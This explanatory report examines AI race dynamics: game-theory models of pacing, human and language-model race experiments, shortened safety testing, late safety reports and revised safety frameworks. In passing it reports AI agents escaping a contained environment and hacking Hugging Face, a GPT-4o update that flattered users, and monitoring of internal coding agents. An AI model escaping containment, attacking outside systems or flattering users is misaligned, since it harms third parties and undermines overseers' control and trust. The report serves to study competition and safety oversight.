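In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety, which includes alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the most capable AI stays at or below the level that current safety can handle. Beyond that boundary, the hazard rate stays the same or rises as capabilities pull further ahead. Pacing means deliberately advancing more slowly than possible. In this model, firms pace by both moving along the boundary at speed g.

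Suppose a firm's profits grow at rate α because of its own full-speed development and shrink at rate β because of its rival's. Profits then grow at α − β if both firms race, and at g(α − β) if both pace. The danger of racing changes over time, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would give the same payoff as racing from the safety boundary.

Starting from that boundary, joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, that minimum is 0.1, or 10 percent a year. Racing then makes profits grow by 20 percent a year instead of 10, but an effective hazard above 10 percent a year outweighs the extra growth.

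This condition compares two joint outcomes, but each firm controls only its own speed. Two cutoffs in the effective hazard determine which outcomes can last as equilibria. Below 0.1, permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the joint-racing payoff by racing. The lower cutoff therefore equals the minimum hazard at which joint pacing is better for the firms than joint racing. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, which doesn't depend on β. It is 0.25 when α is 0.5 and β is 0.3.

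Between 0.1 and 0.25, both pacing and constant racing are equilibria. At 0.15, for example, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other always to race. Above 0.25, of the two, only pacing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that is slightly ahead would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 would halve both cutoffs. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the firms prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger in the meantime. An attempt to slow down can therefore fail even if it would have worked earlier.

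Hidden capabilities weaken restraint because they give a cheater time to build a lead. If a firm can keep new models secret for L years before deploying them, and it races while its rival paces, it will be (1 − g)L ahead when the rival finds out. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races forever. The following results use the same α, β and g, a discount rate of 0.3 and a constant hazard rate beyond the boundary. At a hazard rate of 0.15, pacing can be sustained if secrecy lasts no more than about 22 months. At 0.11, where pacing is barely better than racing, the limit is only about four months. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff of 0.25, pacing can be sustained however long secrecy lasts.

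Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators track a company's internal progress. The case may be stronger than their model implies, because they assume that an undeployed AI system creates no danger. If such a system could escape or cause harm during testing, secrecy would also hide part of the risk.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly about what one player's restraint can achieve. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the race, so a player that waits loses the prize to its rival and still faces the same danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning and reacting to each other. If one slows down, the other may slow down too, and the danger then falls for both. The firm that is behind also keeps some profits, whereas the follower in Tan's model gets almost nothing.

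The results become more similar when these assumptions change. If Tan's players can wait together, the threat of a large enough disaster gives them a reason to. If Fudenberg and Koh's firms can't see each other stop or don't trust each other, they may race until disaster. Competition between AI developers has so far looked more like a series of releases than a single decisive deployment, and companies a few months behind have survived. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better, but AGI that let its owner dominate every rival would fit Tan's.

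### How large the effect might be

Gan also quantifies the effect of a shared danger. Three racing labs would get through the hypothetical run-up to superhuman AI scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the run-up to 69 months and reduce that chance to 6 percent. The rule would nearly halt capability research, allowing it 0.06 percent of computing power instead of 50 percent. If the rule could add at most 12 months, the best outcome would be a 30-month run-up with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

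The danger doesn't cancel out completely in Gan's model, because each lab adds to it through its own speed. But with three labs, each counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the rest is an externality. Under a common rule, another month of delay would be justified if it lowered the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates, by at least 0.25 percentage points. The externality triples the reduction a lab needs before it accepts the delay, to 0.75 points.

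A racing lab also wants to win a commercial prize, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 points, to about 8.3. The 7.5 points are the product of the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates (0.075 a month), the number of rivals (two) and the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). At that sensitivity, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

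The resulting risk is harder to divide between the contest and the externality, because the split depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because ignoring two-thirds of the danger strengthens every other reason to hurry, including the prize. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent and the externality becomes the larger cause.

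One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as the one from a common rule. Most of that drop comes from removing the danger posed by the restrained lab itself, since the chance would fall to about 61 percent even if the rivals didn't respond. Gan also finds that the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

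In this model, complete openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule would. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, labs publish more slowly and less completely. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the same findings.

These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent all come from a worked example published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research, then set the contest's sensitivity so that they would. The 18 months are therefore an input, and the contest looks important partly because Gan fitted it to a speed that was already assumed.

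The assumptions also limit where the model applies. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, or the period lasts less than about 13 months, the labs won't choose the assumed research share at any contest sensitivity. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were between 5 and 10 percent, though the questions weren't about a full-speed race. Each lab also chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't slow down in response to a rival's restraint or speed up to punish a rival's haste. Those reactions sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

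## How people and language models behave in experimental races

The developers in the models so far calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a race in which players copy whatever seems to work for others, as real people often do. Pairs of players from a large population race to complete a fixed number of development steps. Being safe slightly reduces a player's payoff in each round, while being unsafe does not and is s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and players who finish together share it. A player who is always unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one who is unsafe half the time does so with probability p/2. Strategies with higher payoffs are then copied by more players.

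Suppose the prize is 100 and the earnings from each round are small enough to ignore. Two safe players get 50 each. Two unsafe players also get 50 each but finish s times as fast, so over the same period each earns an average of 50s(1 − p), where 1 − p is their chance of survival. Joint safety therefore earns more when p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent if s is 1.5.

But unsafe play can spread even when p is well above that level. Against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe player averages 25, because it gets half the prize or nothing. An unsafe player gets either the whole prize or half of it, and gets it sooner, so it averages 75s(1 − p). Safe play spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range from 33 to 78 percent the dilemma zone, because players become unsafe even though they would all earn more if they were all safe. The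 upper end of the zone rises with more players in each race, since a single unsafe player can take the prize from all the others. If the prize is very distant, the earnings from each round matter more and safe strategies usually win. Players can then stay safe even when they would earn more together by being unsafe.

These results assume that anyone can race anyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues found much less unsafe play when a few players compete with very many others and most compete with only a few. Their simulated populations had at least 100 members, so the result is hard to apply to an industry with about a dozen frontier developers.

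### The game

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han adapted the race model into an online game for people, and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one rival. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's current choice. Safe development advanced a company by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2.

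Unsafe choices also paid slightly more in each round, but they raised the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only the winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback. The risk was the share of a player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

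A player who always chose Safe could expect 59 units against a rival who did the same, and 5 against one who always chose Unsafe. The table shows what a player who always chose Unsafe could expect.

| Maximum risk | Against an always Safe rival | Against an always Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 12 | 7 |

If these were the only two strategies, Unsafe would be better whichever one the rival chose at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 and 90 percent, this would be a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice.

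### What predicted an unsafe choice

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly recorded two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56 percent in both groups. They also expected choices to depend on people's appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand by offering six gambles, from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble a person picked did not predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

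The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But the groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the maximum risk had no clear effect.

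In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards, the researchers found that people copy a rival's unsafe choice and take more risks when behind. They designed this analysis after their hypotheses had failed, which makes it more likely to pick up chance patterns.

The evidence for copying is stronger. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round multiplies a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (95 percent confidence interval about 1.3 to 2.7; coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. The estimate applies to a participant whose own last choice was Safe and whose position in the race was average, with the maximum risk, first-round choice and personal characteristics held fixed.

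Even this result depends on the method. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout the race, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), equivalent to an increase of only about a third in the odds. Neither regression shows that the rival's choice caused the response, because both players' choices also depend on everything that happened earlier.

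The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players have just chosen Safe, each step behind raises a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent (coefficient per step ahead = −0.296, p = 0.048). Without the first-round choice in the regression, the effect is smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). The estimate also changes sign for a participant who has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, with each step ahead raising the odds by about 19 percent. This analysis doesn't test the mathematical models' prediction that close rivals take more risks, because it measures who is ahead, not how close the race is.

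### Four strategies, and a rival for everyone

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe, and both then copy the rival's previous choice. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that, under strong imitation, the model predicts 99 percent Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent.

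Real participants changed far less than that. The version of the model that best fits their choices has a lot of random experimentation and very weak imitation. In that version, a player who compares strategies would switch to one that earns 50 units more only 62 percent of the time. A model with so much noise can reproduce the averages even if people didn't use these four strategies.

Conditionally Safe does well at the highest risk because losing the race protects it from the setback. Against an Always Unsafe rival, its safe first move leaves it half a step behind for the rest of the race. It loses the prize, but its expected earnings are about 17 units, compared with 7 for another Always Unsafe player. This advantage would not carry over to a real catastrophe, because an AI developer couldn't escape a global disaster by coming second. In the original race model, sharing the setback among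 the players does not change the dilemma zone when the prize is near, but this experiment did not test how people respond to shared harm.

The stakes were also small. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn at most £5 more, which is little to lose compared with a company or a career. They were members of the public who had signed up to a research website, and they had no colleagues, regulators or reputation to worry about.

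The experiment's most important limit as evidence that racing erodes safety is that every participant had a rival. Participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time, but they might have done so just as often alone, since it paid more in every round and moved them forward faster. Measuring how much competition itself reduced care would require a group with the same payments and risks but no competitor. The experiment does offer some evidence of how people react to a rival's behaviour once they are racing.

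### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Five were small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Opus 5 at 33 percent.

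The next table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk for the five small models. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

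The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, and did so much more than people did. Opus 5 reacted most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human averages but seems to have played differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Sonnet 5 was 51 percent, close to that for people, although it chose Unsafe far less often than they did.

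People also played in more varied ways. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns. The human participants produced all eleven, while every Opus 5 race followed one of two. Some of this difference is expected, because the comparison is between hundreds of different people and repeated runs of one model on one prompt. Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A user's instructions may therefore matter more than the model's default tendencies.

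It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on an eighth model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The other seven may have understood the race much better, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that a model understood the risks.

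Races with more than two companies involved only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84 to 87 percent of the time, up from about 55 percent in the two-company game. The extra rivals may not have caused that increase, because the prompt and the payoffs also changed. When every company chose Safe, each earned 1 unit per round in the two-company game but lost 0.2 in the five-company game. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, the results neither confirm nor refute the prediction that more competitors make safety harder to sustain.

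GPT-5-nano did take more risks when behind in these larger races, choosing Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent when leading or tied for the lead. The pattern reversed when the prompt described a bold executive, with 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suggest that the leaders were ahead because they had often chosen Unsafe. Race position in the human experiment is difficult to interpret for the same reason.

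### Games played by experts

Simulation games give players more choices than Safe and Unsafe. The best-known one about AI competition is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies. In a typical game, four teams, perhaps the United States, China and two companies, sit around a table with cards and dice for four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

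*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. They usually saw companies in the games race each other. The companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI.

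These observations are weak evidence for the safety-erosion claim. The game's designers decided how much players had to give up for safety, how quickly research advanced and what the winner gained, so the rules may have produced the race. The players also knew they were playing a game about advanced AI, and the facilitators' expectations could have influenced how they ran it and what they remembered. No comparison group played with the same technology but without rivals.

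Intelligence Rising is meant to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It was never meant to be a controlled experiment. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that he hoped to use it to help the Trump administration see the need for coordination. He also said that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. None of the two-player games can represent such changes.

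## What competition does to testing and release inside companies

A real developer chooses between safety and speed through many small decisions, some before a model finishes training, whereas participants in the experimental races chose in a single move. During training, the developer's staff save versions of the model, called checkpoints, and test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users. Outside testers get access for a few days or weeks. The developer describes the results in a safety report, usually called a system card or model card, and its leaders decide whether to release the model.

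A developer could shorten any of these steps in response to a rival's launch, but some cuts save much more time than others. Automated tests may take only hours, so dropping them saves little. An expert's search for a way around a model's safeguards can take weeks and is harder to speed up. A developer in a rush therefore saves the most time by cutting slow human work, which is also how testers find dangers that nobody thought to write a test for.

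### From six months to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It allowed six months for safety testing, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. But Microsoft gave some of the public access to the model through its Bing search engine five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

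OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege in a 2025 lawsuit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to get ahead of Google. They say this cut months of planned testing to a week. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. If the company's records support the allegation about the date, they would be unusually direct evidence that a rival's launch shortened safety testing.

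In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM quotes one tester who called the change "reckless" and said the company should be getting more cautious. Another person told the Financial Times that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

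Other outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the same Financial Times report. The six months and the few days are also not directly comparable, because the six months cover the whole period before GPT-4's release, while the few days are what some testers had with a later model. OpenAI had shown an early version of o3, the model it was about to release, in December 2024 and invited outside researchers to apply to test it. Testing time probably still fell a great deal.

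### Launch dates that moved

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman openly linked OpenAI's schedule to its rival, writing that "we will pull up some releases". He didn't say which ones, or whether OpenAI would save the time by shortening safety tests, speeding up engineering or announcing finished products sooner.

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, though The Verge had reported that the company originally planned to release it later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the model had been in development for many months and the code red was not why it came out that week. Both accounts could be true, since a company can work on a model for months and still move its launch by a week or two.

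Some of this hurry is harmless. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released competing coding models within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both had planned to launch at the same time, but that Anthropic moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. That is too little time to have come from skipping a meaningful safety test.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex that day, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out protections that its own rules required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute is about what the rules meant, and it doesn't show that Anthropic's launch had anything to do with the missing protections.

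### Reports that came after the model

Companies have also released models first and explained their safety later. The table gives four cases from 2025.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days |

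Google said its March release was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI first offered deep research only to its highest-paying subscribers and published the report as it gave more people access. These explanations have some merit, but customers could use all four products before they could read how the companies had tested them.

A company may finish testing and then take weeks to write up the results, so a late report doesn't mean that the tests were late. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) asked xAI, now SpaceXAI, to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4.

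This shortcut has become riskier since January 2026, when a California law began requiring large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The law applies to their rivals too, so a company that waits for its report no longer falls behind competitors who obey it.

### What outside testers get

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asks AI companies for the longest continuous period that any outside tester had with their best model before release. OpenAI answered between two and three weeks for both GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026. Google DeepMind's answer fell from more than three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to between two and three weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Google DeepMind noted that testers of the earlier model had continued working after its launch, so the two answers may not measure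 the same thing.

Outside testing has become more thorough in some respects since 2025, and these figures don't show a collapse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the American and British governments' AI institutes among the testers of GPT-5.5, along with several specialist organisations. OpenAI gave some of them versions of the model that refused fewer requests, which makes dangerous abilities easier to find. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do by themselves, had early access but chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity, which more time from OpenAI would not have fixed.

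The testers don't control what the public learns, though. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its safety reports, and testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of the findings. It also told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the tests and the release, but the model card did not mention these changes.

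OpenAI also reported that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after many of its own staff were using the model. Meta said it completed outside tests of its model before broad internal use. The order matters because a model can do damage even if it hasn't been released. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI effectively lost control of its technology.

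Competition gives companies a reason to use a model internally as early as possible, because it can speed up their research before they sell it to anyone. A company could therefore take its time over the public release and still rush internal use, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI says it monitors its internal coding agents with a second AI model that reads their reasoning and reports suspicious actions. This precaution detects problems when the agents are already at work.

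Companies seem most likely to drop the slowest tests. Human uplift trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without an AI model's help. They are slower than automated tests because researchers have to recruit people and wait for them to finish. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Claude Opus 4.7, and the Future of Life Institute found none for any of the nine flagship models it assessed in July 2026. Anthropic may have had a good reason to skip them for Opus 4.7, since it judged that model less capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed.

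### What the AI Safety Index measures

The institute's index is the best-known attempt to compare companies over time. For the July 2026 edition, staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded the companies from F (0) to A+ (4.3), weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score. The table compares the overall scores with the grades for risk assessment, the area that covers testing.

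| Company | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, Dec 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D | F |

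Mistral, a French company that joined the index in July, came last with 0.33. The average for the other eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39, almost entirely because of companies outside the top three. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03 points. The drop in risk assessment from B to C+ is more substantial and affected the two companies with the best reputation for testing.

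These changes don't directly measure how careful the companies are. Two of the eight experts from December had left by July and a new one had joined. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Above all, the index rewards disclosure. xAI answered the survey in 2025 but not in 2026, and its score fell sharply, while Meta did the opposite and its score rose. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and can't easily distinguish poor safety from poor transparency.

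In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved their grades the following year, even though competition was growing and the Financial Times was reporting shorter tests, so the longer trend isn't a simple decline either. Better grades don't necessarily mean more testing, because a company can publish more about its testing while doing less of it. The grades also reflect the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

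### What staff said when they left

Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, until he resigned in May 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that he had disagreed with the company's leaders over safety and felt that the company put products first. He then joined Anthropic, which might suggest that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

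Jacob Coxon's resignation makes that less convincing. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. When he left Anthropic on September 8, 2026, he wrote in a post that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). He also said in an interview that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners (described by Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He gave up his equity to leave.

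Giving up shares in such a valuable company is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but weaker evidence about testing. He worked on pretraining, which comes before most safety tests, so he could see how fast the companies were advancing but not necessarily what their testers had to leave out. His remark about cutting corners is also about racing in general, and doesn't identify a test that Anthropic shortened because of a rival.

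Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Companies seldom concede so much to a critic, but Coxon's warning supported the case for a slowdown that Amodei was about to make in an essay. The essay appeared on September 12, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI soon backed the call for a slowdown.

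### Models that companies held back

Developers have also delayed models that they could have sold. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers about a year later, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Anthropic explained in 2023 that the gap between Claude and models already available to the public had narrowed. Competition ended the delay, but ChatGPT's release had also removed much of the reason for it, because Anthropic could reasonably think that releasing Claude had become less harmful.

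In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years, saying it needed more safety tests before a release it couldn't reverse. Chinese companies were releasing strong open-weight models at the time, and Moonshot published Kimi K2 the same day OpenAI announced the delay. OpenAI waited until August 5, a modest delay of less than a month, even though Moonshot's release had given it a reason to hurry.

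Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was more costly. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, and the Future of Life Institute reports that some of its attacks cost less than $50 to produce. Anthropic kept using the model itself but gave up sales to most customers in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic sold a successor with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

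Safety reports have become longer too, at least at some companies. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had 60 pages in 2023, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 had 120 in 2025. Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had only six. Length is a poor measure of care, because a developer can run hundreds of automated tests and publish all the results without examining any of them closely.

A more useful step would be to give outside evaluators permanent access to a developer's systems, at the same level as its employees. Amodei promised this for Anthropic in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Evaluators could then examine models during training, instead of in a short window before launch. Anthropic made this promise without waiting for its rivals, so at least one developer thinks it can take this precaution alone and still compete.

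### Whether rivals caused the change

OpenAI attributes its shorter tests to automation, which is plausible. Software can now try thousands of harmful requests overnight, which would once have taken a team weeks. Testers who have examined several similar models also know where to look for problems in the next one.

Newer releases are often smaller updates. Google DeepMind did not count Gemini 3.1 Pro as a new flagship under its safety rules, and referred readers to its longer report on Gemini 3 Pro. Testing a small update for less time makes sense, but several small updates can add up to a large change. Companies should therefore compare each update with the last model that received a full set of tests.

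More frequent releases also make testing time per model misleading. Suppose a company used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of testing, and now releases eight a year after two weeks of testing each. Testing time per model has fallen by 92 percent, but testing time per year has fallen by only 38 percent, from 26 weeks to 16. But competition may be the reason the company releases eight models instead of one.

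Companies also have reasons to hurry that don't depend on a particular rival, such as pleasing investors before a stock-market listing or giving users what they like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial had liked the update. In its account of the mistake, OpenAI blamed the weight it gave to those users' ratings and didn't mention a competitor's launch.

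A comparison with a developer that has no rivals would help, but there has never been one at the frontier. The closest substitute is OpenAI before ChatGPT, when few companies sold anything similar. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months longer than its later models, but that could have been because GPT-4 was an unfamiliar kind of product, or because the company had fewer automated tests or much less experience.

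Researchers could separate these causes using the companies' records. For each model, they would need the dates on which training and each test began and ended, the version each tester received, the tests the company planned but dropped, and every change to the launch date with the reason for it. They could then compare models whose testing coincided with a rival's unexpected launch to models whose testing did not.

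Suppose tests were planned to take 20 days for both groups, but took 12 days for the first group and, in the same months, 17 for the second. Automation and experience should shorten testing for both groups, so they might explain three of the eight days lost in the first. The rival's launch would probably explain the other five. Researchers would also have to count the serious faults found after release. If the hurried models had no more faults than the others, the company may have cut only wasted time.

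Outsiders can't do this yet, because companies choose which dates to publish. The Raine lawsuit could bring out the records for GPT-4o. Anthropic's permanent evaluators could keep such records for its future models and publish them if the company allows it. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire independent auditors and give them unredacted documents. The auditors will check whether a company followed its own safety rules, so they will learn why a launch date moved only if they ask.

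## How safety commitments are rewritten when rivals move

An AI company's safety framework sets out the dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. If these rules become too burdensome, the company can break them or rewrite them, and an auditor who checks only for compliance will object only if it breaks them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written down what they might do if a competitor is less careful.

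### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, let the company release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower, regardless of what rivals did. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception for when another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, which in practice means lowering them. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, and it must also announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

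OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions. A group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception, along with a statement from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, that the race to the bottom was speeding up.

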